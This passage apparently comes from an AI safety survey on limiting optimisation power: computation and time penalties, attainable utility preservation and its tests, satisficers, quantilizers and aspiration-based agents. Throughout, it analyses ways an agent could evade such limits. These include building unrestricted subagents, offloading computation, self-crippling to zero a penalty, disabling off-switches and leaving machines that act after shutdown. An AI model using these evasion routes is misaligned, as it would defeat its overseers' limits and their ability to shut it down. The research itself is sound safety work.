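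In practice it is hard to separate the computation an agent uses to choose a plan from what it uses to carry the plan out. Kinniment therefore expects a real penalty to cover both, which would favour simple plans as well as short searches. It could also give an agent a reason to switch itself off. Her example is an agent with a set of increasingly hard puzzles. Once it is confident of its answers, the penalty for more checking outweighs the gain, and the agent does best by using no further computation. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it does best by giving up immediately.

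### How the charge protects itself, and how it fails

Any practical definition of thinking will miss some cases. An agent might, for example, move its calculations to a machine that the penalty doesn't cover. Kinniment argues that the penalty partly prevents this, because an agent penalised for searching is less likely to find and choose such a trick.

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 exploits a gap, and that these plans score higher than all others. An agent that faces no penalty for searching will eventually find one, but an agent that stops at the first plan in the best fifth will choose such a plan only 0.5% of the time. Even a badly written penalty therefore gives some protection if it makes the agent search less.

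However, the risk of escape accumulates over many decisions. If it is 0.5% per decision, the agent has a 39% chance of having escaped after a hundred decisions and 99% after a thousand. After a complete escape, nothing makes the agent search mildly, so it returns to full maximisation at the next step. Kinniment concludes that one would need a very low chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard.

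Partial escapes from the penalty can build on one another. If a trick cuts the penalty per plan to a quarter, the agent in the ticket example looks at ten plans instead of five, which doubles its chance of finding the next trick. Kinniment expects that this could cause sudden, hard-to-predict changes in behaviour, for example when a developer slightly adjusts the penalty or the agent comes to expect larger rewards.

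The argument also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that there are plenty of other good plans and that tricks are rare among the first ones the agent considers. Moving a calculation to another computer is ordinary engineering, and as Wahi noted, an exploit can lie close to a system's normal behaviour. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents, though she considers the direction somewhat promising.

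### Charging for time

Linda Linsefors proposed a simpler penalty in 2019. The agent chooses a time T at which to finish, and its score is the utility of the world's state at T minus a penalty for the time taken. Because the utility has an upper limit, further work eventually adds less utility than the penalty subtracts. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, a painter that has reached 0.99 has no reason to work for more than another hour.

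Linsefors prefers this to a penalty on impact because the world can change in so many ways that measuring impact without building in human values is almost impossible. But a penalty on time alone rewards finishing quickly by any means. An AI painter that commandeers every robot in town finishes sooner and receives a smaller penalty. Since its utility depends only on the state of the world at time T, it also has no reason to avoid damage that appears later.

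*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (2015) applies the penalty on computation to planning. An ordinary AI asked for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips might, like the pink-car system, propose something extreme for a tiny gain in certainty. The post instead proposes that the AI minimise the time it takes to find a plan with a 90% chance of success, as judged by a separate prediction program. The AI could then stop without designing new technology or making itself more intelligent. Developers could also penalise long plans, which would make it harder to hide complicated designs in them.

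The method works only for tasks with a clear test of success, so nobody could use it to ask for as many paperclips as possible. According to the post, the AI would still exploit any loophole it found in the task.

Commenters asked why the plan that is quickest to find should be the safest. The reply was that a less powerful mind could have found it too, and people don't worry about humans taking over the world. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary humans have thought of many dangerous plans. Another commenter doubted the prediction program, because a system whose only goal is accuracy might seek all the world's computing power. The post's defender answered that a program can make predictions without being an agent, and that the planner could use its own estimates of success instead.

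One reader objected that limits on time or resources make a system more efficient, and that low power is at most a by-product. This seems the most serious objection, because an agent penalised for every step has a reason to find methods that achieve more per step.

### Computation without steering, and steering without computation

Whether penalising search also penalises optimisation depends on how optimisation is defined. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper counts a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possibilities according to some objective. Under that definition, a penalty on search directly penalises optimisation. The link is much weaker for measures based on outcomes or behaviour.

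A penalty on computation would hardly affect a program that plays perfect chess by looking up the best move for each position in a table, because a lookup takes almost no computation. But it would heavily penalise a program that adds 1 to a number forever, which can use as much electricity as a data centre supplies without steering anything.

The amount of computation needed per bit of optimisation varies even among programs that search. Suppose a program has to find one particular number among 1,048,576, which takes 20 bits of optimisation. If it guesses at random, it needs about a million guesses. If it is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower, 20 guesses are enough to identify it. A limit of 1,000 guesses would almost always stop the first search before it succeeded and would have no effect on the second. A developer therefore can't convert a limit on computation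 into a limit in bits without knowing how efficiently the system searches.

Training adds to the problem, because a neural network can settle on an extreme plan almost at once if training already did the searching, much as the chess table contains calculations done earlier. Kosoy's measure deals with this by counting storage and preparation as well as running time. Kinniment lists the computation used in training among the issues she hasn't yet considered.

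### Charging for changes in ability

Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a given goal from its current situation. For example, a painter's attainable utility for many goals falls if their workshop burns down. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals.

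The reasoning is that actions which affect one goal tend to affect many others. Spilling paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and breaking equipment interferes with every goal that requires the equipment. One of the affected goals is probably the one the developers should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve a range of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if nobody has specified it. The developers can then correct their mistake before the agent does irreversible damage.

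Let R be the reward for the agent's main goal, and let ∅ be the null action, which means doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s,a) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

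λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the total for doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. For this to work, those rewards must be positive.

Here is an example with three auxiliary goals for a painting robot, treating each plan as a single action:

| Attainable utility | Do nothing | Paint one car | Turn everything into pink cars | Take over every workshop in town |
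|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the floor clean | 10 | 9.8 | 0 | 12 |
| Building bicycles | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 40 |
| Earning money | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 48 |
| Total change | 0 | 0.4 | 30 | 70 |
| Change divided by 30 | 0 | 0.013 | 1 | 2.33 |

Suppose each of the last three plans produces a pink car, which is worth a reward of 1. With λ = 0.67, doing nothing scores 0, painting one car scores 0.99, turning everything into pink cars scores 0.33 and taking over the workshops scores −0.56, so the robot paints one car. If that plan weren't available, the robot would turn everything into pink cars, because that scores higher than doing nothing.

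A developer can reduce this risk by starting with a large λ, lowering it slowly, and stopping as soon as the robot does something useful. In the example, painting one car becomes better than doing nothing when λ falls below 75, while turning everything into pink cars does so only when λ falls below 1. This approach works only if useful plans become worthwhile at a much higher λ than disastrous ones, which the developer has to assume for plans nobody has tried. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ. They adjust theirs after each observed mistake, which suits only mistakes that people can notice and survive.

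The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, even though greater ability could also help with the right goal. Turner and his co-authors included gains with shutdown in mind. Suppose an agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding would leave it with more ability than being switched off, so a penalty only on losses would give it no reason to accept the shutdown.

AUP limits how much an agent changes what it could do, and what an agent could do is closer to physical power than to steering. Like other low-impact agents, an agent under AUP may still optimise as hard as it can. Turner has speculated that optimising that hard would count as impact, because thinking uses energy, but he doesn't claim to know how an agent would respond.

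### The gridworld tests

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five tiny worlds, in which the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task. A hidden score deducted 2 if it caused a particular side effect:

- **Crate:** pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
- **Person:** bumping into someone who is walking back and forth.
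- **Off-switch:** disabling the switch before a shutdown.
- **Vase:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back so that it breaks.
- **Pallet:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent's 30 auxiliary goals were randomly generated, so none described these side effects. The researchers also tested variants of the method and an older method, *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach.

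| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned by trial and error | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
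| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the claim that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, at least in worlds with a few dozen states.

The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared each action with doing nothing for only one step. An agent with two steps in which to disable the switch can wait one step and still disable it on the next. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, then with the discounting used in the tests, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. The successful version compared the results nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world, which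 real systems don't have.

The tests also showed that a large penalty can make an agent useless. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. It therefore incurred a penalty of exactly λ when it earned its reward of 1, and for any λ above 1 it never finished its task.

### A larger test in SafeLife

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, with billions of possible states. Its creators, Wainwright and Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP needed further research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

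The agent moved around a grid and earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Its rewards did not depend on the green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

Training used a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed by hand. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. Making that number large became the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task under the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

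| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

In another set of runs on the easy task, AUP caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent and earned 98% of its reward, so the 28% may be a favourable result. The researchers also tested a much simpler penalty for any change from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP when the task was to remove red cells and when there were more green cells. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simple penalty usually wandered around without earning any reward.

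The researchers measured performance on the same levels they had used for training. AUP also did better on side effects in a separate comparison with new levels in every episode, though side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew. As the researchers raised λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. They note that AUP restrains only the behaviour the agent has learned, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

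These results from 2019 and 2020 show that the penalty can prevent side effects that its designers never listed. They provide little evidence about how the penalty would work on a system that can reason about it and look for gaps in it, because none of these agents could do that.

### Choosing the auxiliary goals and the null action

The auxiliary goals determine which changes the agent is penalised for. Turner and his co-authors suggest using goals from earlier tasks. A robot that has learned to handle vases, clean floors and run machines would be penalised for breaking vases, making a mess or interfering with the machines, without a separate rule for each. Random goals need less preparation but may miss what matters. In SafeLife, the researchers also tried a random formula in place of the trained network's number. It worked well when new cells appeared at random but only slightly reduced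 side effects in the other tasks.

The choice of null action determines which outcomes the agent can bring about without penalty. In the gridworlds, an agent that compared outcomes with the starting state had a reason to prevent any change, so it stopped the pallet. An agent that compared outcomes with a world in which it had never acted put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. An agent that compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoided both mistakes.

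Comparing an action with doing nothing creates a different problem when doing nothing is dangerous. If the null action for a self-driving car at 100 km/h is letting go of the wheel, a crash soon destroys most of what the car could do. Steering safely then makes a large difference to the car's abilities and is penalised, while letting the crash happen is not.

### Penalising only gains in the agent's own goal

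In 2020, Turner proposed a revised penalty to fix a flaw in the original. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. An agent could gain enormous power over people while building a device that would stop it from using that power to stay on. Its measured ability to stay on would hardly change, so the original penalty would be almost zero.

Turner's solution is to use the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal. An agent usually seeks power to achieve that goal, so power that helps with it should show up in the measure. He also stopped charging for reward that the agent earns immediately and for losses of ability. Write V(s) for the most reward the agent could expect from situation s, and s_a and s_∅ for the situations that follow an action and the null action. The revised penalty is

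$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\;E[V(s_a)]-E[V(s_\varnothing)]\big)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. A very capable agent could begin a takeover a minute later with almost the same result, so both the gain from starting now and the loss from waiting are tiny. Dividing the gain by the loss keeps the penalty large.

For example, suppose a painting robot could earn at most 20 from now on, but only 18 if it waits (ignoring discounting). Painting a car now earns 1 and leaves 18 for later, the same as after waiting, so there is no penalty. Buying a second robot earns nothing now but leaves 20 for later. The gain in ability is 2 and the loss from waiting is also 2, so the penalty is the full λ.

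Turner tested the revision in the off-switch world with an agent that learned by trial and error. The agent left the switch alone whenever λ was above 0.125. Under the original version, λ had to be above 1 for this to happen, and the agent then did not finish the task.

Readers found problems with the revision. One noticed that a very good immediate opportunity makes the denominator large, which reduces the penalty for gains in ability. If the agent would lose 1,000 by waiting, it could increase its future prospects by 100 and incur a penalty of only a tenth of λ. An agent might create such opportunities deliberately, for example by giving up distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that a cap on rewards might prevent this, and that experiments could partly test for such incentives.

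Another reader worried that the revision penalises harmless long-term planning. Suppose an agent can earn a small reward at every step, or work through several unrewarded steps towards a much larger one. The revision penalises each unrewarded step because it brings the large reward closer and so increases the agent's attainable utility, even if the agent acquires no new resources. The agent may therefore keep collecting the small reward. Turner agreed that there might be a better way to formalise doing a task without gaining power. He also didn't consider the revised formula safe for a highly capable AI, partly because Armstrong had found a way around it using a second agent.

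Like a penalty on computation, both versions of AUP rely on the agent caring about the reward or utility function that contains the penalty. If training has produced a robot that wants to hoard paint, its calculated ability to paint cars may not rise even as its store of paint grows. Turner has since added a warning to his posts on AUP that treating reward functions as specifying an AI's goals is a misconception.

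## Delegation, self-modification and whose optimisation is counted

Each of these limits applies to one agent, which can obey it exactly while something else does the optimising. The agent might build a second agent, rewrite its own program, or start a process that continues optimising without it. A *subagent* is anything an agent creates or recruits to do its work.

### Satisficers that turn into maximisers

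The problem arises even for a satisficer. Suppose a painting robot accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car. As Arbital points out, a plan with a 99.999999% chance passes the same test. If the robot can edit its own program, it would probably accept the plan "become a maximiser, then paint the car".

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gave a general reason. For a utility function U,

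$$E[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}]\;\ge\;E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. (The exception is a world where others punish maximisers.) If a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its target, a maximiser given the same plan would meet the target too. For a program that can improve itself, turning into a maximiser may be the easier route.

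A commenter, BruceyB, described a game show in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, the satisficer, aims for an expected nine paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets eight if she loses. If she wins, she is offered nine, and gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she first rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Another reader replied that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. Armstrong agreed, but took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway.

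Outside such cases, "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. A satisficer has no preference between two plans that both meet its target, so its behaviour depends on how it picks among them, which the definition does not specify. Armstrong later called this undefined behaviour the real problem. If the robot takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the danger depends on how early its search reaches the plan to become a maximiser.

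Some commenters preferred to cap the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. This rules out some absurd gambles, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer would accept that gamble because the expected number is ten, whereas an agent with capped utility would rather make nine. But the capped agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, like the pink-car system, and it has the same reason to pursue tiny gains in certainty.

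Arbital describes the satisficer's weakness using two properties. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of its own way of deciding, and *reflectively stable* if it also has no reason to replace its way of deciding or to build an agent that decides differently. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it would accept a plan to build another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because it would also accept a plan to build a maximiser. A maximiser normally has both properties, since by Armstrong's inequality no replacement would serve its goal better.

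The change needn't involve a whole new agent. Many steps in a program's reasoning pick one option from a ranked list, and writing "take the best" is as easy as writing "take a random good one". Arbital concludes that a satisficer stays mild only if it runs entirely on fixed, known algorithms and never sets up any computation more complicated than a pocket calculator.

### Delegation under a limit on computation

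*The subagent problem is really hard* (Armstrong, 2015) applies the argument to limits on resources. If a developer tells an AI to achieve something within a certain number of computer cycles, the AI can use those cycles to create a subagent with the same goal and no such limit. The AI can get around a limit on energy in the same way. Switching off the original AI afterwards achieves little, because the subagent carries on.

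For example, suppose a robot loses 0.01 utility for every plan it considers on its own chip. It would lose 10 by considering a thousand plans. If setting up a search on a rented computer takes as much effort as considering three plans, the robot loses 0.03 however long the search runs.

Kinniment suggests in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* that an agent with a penalty on computation might be reflectively stable by default, because it still maximises expected utility and so has no reason to change how it decides. This stability is an advantage over satisficers, but it doesn't prevent delegation. One reader expected the agent to build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment replied that an agent that searches less is less likely to find tricks like this one.

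Another reader thought that a penalty for using *negentropy*, roughly the usable order that physical processes consume, would make the system "genuinely bounded". However, Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that subagents tend to evade. Choosing a more fundamental physical quantity doesn't help if the limit covers only the original agent's own use.

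### Delegation under attainable utility preservation

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that AUP often doesn't penalise building a powerful helper, even though it penalises changes in ability. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalised for changes in its ability to reach a red button. The parts of a second robot lie next to the first.

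The first robot builds the second and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. The first robot's best route to the red button stays the same during construction, so there is no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, and because AUP compares each of its actions with doing nothing, the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

A developer could compare outcomes several steps ahead, but the second robot's program can then keep the first robot's abilities at their normal level if the first robot follows the policy used in the comparison, and do anything otherwise. The calculation shows no change because it covers only the case in which the second robot restrains itself. This trick fails if the comparison policy is to do nothing, because the first robot really is doing nothing, so the second would have to restrain itself in reality too.

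Armstrong's results depend on the comparison and on which changes the penalty covers:

| Version of the penalty | Effect of building a second robot |
|---|---|
| Compares an action with doing nothing for one step | Removes the restriction |
| Looks further ahead, assuming a policy other than doing nothing | Removes the restriction |
| Compares with never having acted, penalises gains | Weakens the restriction |
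| Compares with never having acted, penalises losses | Leaves the restriction in place |

In the third row, the second robot can take a short cut past the red button, which the first robot can't do without a penalty. Standing near the button would give the first robot the ability to press it, but having an independent robot stand there does not. The second robot must be independent, because otherwise the first could order it to press the button. The penalty no longer stops the pair from gaining the *ability* to do something, but it still discourages them from doing it.

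Penalties on losses are harder to evade through a subagent. In another version of the example, the second robot has no legs, so the first would have to give up its own. The first robot could then no longer reach the red button, and it would incur the penalty unless the second obeyed it. Armstrong therefore thinks that subagents weaken AUP, which is meant to limit power, more than they weaken relative reachability, which is meant to keep situations within reach.

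An agent can use the same loophole without building anything. If the first robot makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk past the red button without gaining the ability to press it. In general, an agent can reduce a penalty on what it could do by restricting its own future actions.

These are toy examples, and a real agent would have to satisfy many auxiliary goals at once. Armstrong replies that a capable agent would also have many more actions available. It would only need to reduce its penalty below what it would otherwise incur for the task, not to zero.

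Turner's revised penalty, which uses the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal, was partly meant to close the loophole. He argued that if a subagent kept the agent's ability to achieve this goal from rising, the agent would not benefit. Armstrong answered that the subagent could cripple the agent, so that all the agent's actions had the same result, and then pursue the goal on the agent's behalf. Turner considered it somewhat more likely than not that the loophole has no clean solution, though he hadn't yet thought hard about finding one.

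### Why quantilizers are different

A satisficer may build a maximiser every time, but a quantilizer can't if its baseline is human behaviour and people rarely build one. Suppose human painters would release an unrestricted optimiser once in a billion jobs. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would release one at most once in ten million jobs. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 1 bit from the same baseline could release one in about 4% of jobs.

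The quantilizer's guarantee also covers delegated harm without requiring a definition of a subagent, because the harm counted for an action can include any that follows from it, including harm done by a second agent. For the same reason, the upper limit on bits derived earlier from the ratio limit covers a subagent's work.

Even with this guarantee, a plan to build a maximiser probably ranks near the top by expected utility, and only the cap on its probability limits how often a quantilizer chooses it. If the baseline describes software engineers who hand one job in a hundred to a powerful optimiser, and those plans rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one of them every time. If the limit applies to each keystroke separately, the quantilizer can also write a maximiser through a series of individually ordinary steps, just as the robot opens the vault.

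Arbital describes quantilizers as possible progress towards reflectively stable mildness, but not as what developers want. If a good long-term future is very improbable under the status quo, a quantilizer would tend not to achieve it.

### Counting what an agent creates

Even a person who avoids effort might build an AI to do the work, because building it takes limited effort. Arbital's proposed remedy is to include in an agent's total the optimisation done by anything it creates. Building an AI that optimises hard would then count as hard optimisation, though building an equally mild agent could still be acceptable. The total should also include optimisation by *daemons*, which are optimising processes that arise inside a system or in its surroundings, if the agent creates them deliberately or lets them arise as an easy side effect.

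A rule that accepts any successor as mild as the original system would need to set one allowance for all the agents together, because ratio limits multiply across agents just as they do across repeated decisions.

Deciding whose work to include is harder. Kinniment notes that an agent should be responsible for thinking done by its delegates and successors, but not for all future human thinking. Suppose a system tells a chemist why a paint keeps cracking, and the chemist spends the next ten years developing better paints. Those years of thought would have gone differently without the answer. If the measure counts them, giving useful answers will use up much of the system's limit, but if it excludes all human thought, the system can hire or persuade people to do work that isn't counted.

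Yudkowsky's measure avoids part of this problem because it depends only on outcomes. A pink car scores 3 bits whether a robot paints it or hires someone to paint it. But if we measure the state of the world ten years later, the score also includes the chemist's work. A penalty on the robot's own computation has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the work of both the chemist and any subagent.

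Counting only subagents requires defining them, which Armstrong finds almost impossible. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or an idea that spreads through the population and changes how everyone acts. Even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a particular state. If thermostats don't count, an agent can do a great deal of uncounted optimising through similar devices.

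His best definition of a subagent in 2015 was a reactive intelligence with the ability to plan. One might detect a subagent by imagining a large natural disturbance, such as a meteor heading for Earth, and asking whether something would divert the meteor. But an AI could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified.

In 2016, Armstrong tried to grade a created system by how much information it processes. In his example, an AI is about to be put to sleep and can send a robot to open one of 100 doors, only one of which hides a paperclip. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. If it can hear and use an announcement of the right door, it succeeds every time, which is 6.6 bits better than chance. Adding a human guard allows further grades, because the robot could kill the guard with a neutron bomb without looking, aim a cannon at them, or talk its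 way past, and each method takes a different amount of processing. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

He found it more promising to limit the influence of subagents than to ban them. Low-impact methods don't prevent an AI from creating subagents, but they penalise what the subagents do to the world. If the measure of impact has a loophole, however, the subagents can still exploit it.

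Building an obedient subagent may also be hard. One commenter remarked that humans are powerful minds and still don't know how to build an AI that follows their goals. Armstrong replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy and edit their own brains. A program can often copy and edit itself, and once people have built one AI, plenty of tools for building more will exist.

### Interfering with the measurement

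When a developer limits an agent by a measured quantity, the agent gains a reason to affect the measurement, and it can do this even if the measuring instrument works correctly. In Armstrong's AUP example, the second robot's program ensures that the calculation of the first robot's abilities gives the same answer, without anyone tampering with the calculation.

If a regulator measures optimisation by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent has been switched off, the agent could leave a machine that does the same work whenever the agent stops. The two worlds would barely differ, so the agent would score close to zero. Requiring the agent's influence to end when the agent stops creates a different incentive. Armstrong notes that the agent could then create powerful subagents that carefully undo their influence if anyone destroys the agent. The subagents would be free to act for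 as long as the agent survived.

An agent can also interfere with its own estimates. One reader of Armstrong's 2011 post suggested requiring a satisficer to keep its expected utility above the target in future. Armstrong replied that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the target, because its estimate could never fall without new information.

### Aspiration-based agents

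Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues try to design agents that don't maximise an objective. Each agent receives an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable results, and chooses among the many policies that achieve it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the design to several quantities at once. In one example, the task is to buy a total of ten oranges or apples for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

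To illustrate the method with one quantity, suppose a robot should paint four cars on average. It calculates the lowest and highest average it could reach after each possible action. It picks any action freely, say accepting a large order, after which it could average between five and eight cars. Since four is out of reach after that action, it also picks a counteracting one, say closing for the morning, after which it could average between zero and three. It tosses a coin to choose between them, then aims for an average of five cars after the large order or three after closing, which makes the overall average four. It repeats this procedure at every later step.

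With d quantities, the agent uses d + 1 reference policies. Their expected results form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle if d = 2. At each step the agent shifts the acceptable region and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit what the agent can still achieve. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the original region if they start within the reference simplex. The proof assumes the agent has a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state.

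Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but tests in small random worlds suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to d. If the policies' results lay in random directions around the target, the search would take 2d + 1 attempts on average, or seven for three quantities. For a single quantity, Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which agents learned the required values by trial and error instead of calculating them from a model.

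An aspiration can have an upper limit, unlike a satisficer's target. If the painting robot's chance of success must lie between 95% and 99%, it can't always choose the plan with a 99.999999% chance. But it could choose that plan 98% of the time and do nothing otherwise, which gives an overall chance of 98%. The range limits only the average, so any protection against extreme plans has to come from how the agent picks its actions.

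Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for this choice. One is a small KL divergence from a trusted policy. Another is a low *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried:

$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

Here H(s) is the disordering potential in situation s, and H(s,a) is the same quantity after action a, including the randomness of the world. If the agent can press one of eight buttons and each leads to a fixed ending, the potential is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If each button leads to another panel of eight, it is 6 bits. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any such criterion, because that would reintroduce optimisation. They recommend that the agent instead choose at random, with a preference for actions that score well.

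This design still doesn't settle the problem of delegation. A second agent that worked as hard as it could to make the average exactly four cars would also fulfil the aspiration. Heitzig's group has considered a rule against causing other agents to maximise, but left it outside the scope of its project. Disordering potential might discourage the agent from building a powerful machine that it could control, because the machine would give it more ways to cause disorder. But building an independent, fully predictable agent would add nothing to this measure. Armstrong found much the same gap in AUP.

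## What a low measurement says about harm and usefulness

Anyone who limits optimisation power assumes that weaker optimisation is less dangerous and that the loss in usefulness is worth accepting, but both assumptions can be wrong.

Suppose a valve in a chemical plant has two positions, one of which releases poison gas over a town. If the baseline picks a position by tossing a coin, a system that always picks the deadly one exerts only 1 bit of optimisation. Suppose also that an office worker forgets a 40-digit password, and an AI finds it on a slip of paper that it has permission to read. Against a baseline of random digits, entering the right password takes 40 × log₂ 10, or about 133 bits, and harms nobody. A cap of 20 bits would allow the system to release the gas but forbid the AI from entering the password.

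A better baseline helps in both cases. If a trained operator picks the deadly position once in a million times, picking it scores 19.9 bits. If an ordinary assistant would have looked for the slip of paper, finding the password scores close to zero. But even with a good baseline, the number of bits doesn't measure harm, because the surroundings can turn a small choice into a large effect and the number doesn't show what the system is steering towards.

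### Small choices with large effects

Under a ratio limit of M, an agent's expected harm is at most M times the baseline's. Write h for the baseline probability of a disaster and L for the number of people it would kill. Then

$$\text{expected deaths}\;\le\;M\,h\,L$$

A cap in bits fixes only M. With M = 2 and a town of 10,000 people, the limit allows up to 10,000 expected deaths if the baseline tosses a coin, but only 0.02 if the baseline is the trained operator. So a developer can't reuse a cap for a new job without estimating h and L again.

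Those estimates are hard when nobody can foresee the large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice rather than Bob, partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung the result, so they compare what someone could predict in advance. If the AI has no idea how apricots will affect the vote, Alice's chances are the same with either breakfast, and the AI has not steered the election. If it can predict the voter's reaction, the same breakfast might raise her chances from 50% to 100%, which is 1 bit.

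Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, described a further problem with unpredictable effects in her reply to Turner's question to other researchers, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Even taking a different route to work may change which people are eventually born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. Humans deal with this by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. If a penalty on an AI ignored all other effects, the AI might cause them deliberately. The easiest remedy Krakovna could see was to restrict the AI's ability to model the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

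### What the system steers towards

Choosing one molecule out of a million takes 19.9 bits, whether it is the best medicine or the strongest poison. Armstrong complained in 2012 that bits don't measure how good a solution is, and they don't measure how bad it is either.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had a similar doubt about impact measures. He wants AI systems to help people negotiate, enforce agreements and manage new technology as the world changes faster and faster. Doing this well would itself change a great deal, and he questions whether terrible outcomes involve objectively more impact than the intended ones. He also thinks people are more likely to lose control gradually, over months or years, than in one dramatic act. That could happen without any single act exceeding a cap on its strength.

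### What a limit can still exclude

The best argument for a limit is that it can make disasters that require many improbable steps extremely unlikely. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and the baseline takes each one only 1% of the time, even after all the earlier steps have succeeded. The baseline probability of the whole chain is then 10⁻²⁰, or 66 bits. If a ratio limit of 1,000 covers the whole plan, the agent carries out the takeover with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁷. This bound holds even if nobody has thought of the plan beforehand or knows the agent's real goal.

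This argument assumes that catastrophe is rare under the baseline, which is true of the ten-step takeover but not of the valve set by a coin toss. A limit therefore protects people much better from disasters that a system would have to engineer than from those that a single careless act could cause.

Another argument for a limit is that a weaker optimiser exploits an imperfect goal less, as Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models suggest. But a limit helps only if the errors in the goal get worse with stronger optimisation, which doesn't always happen.

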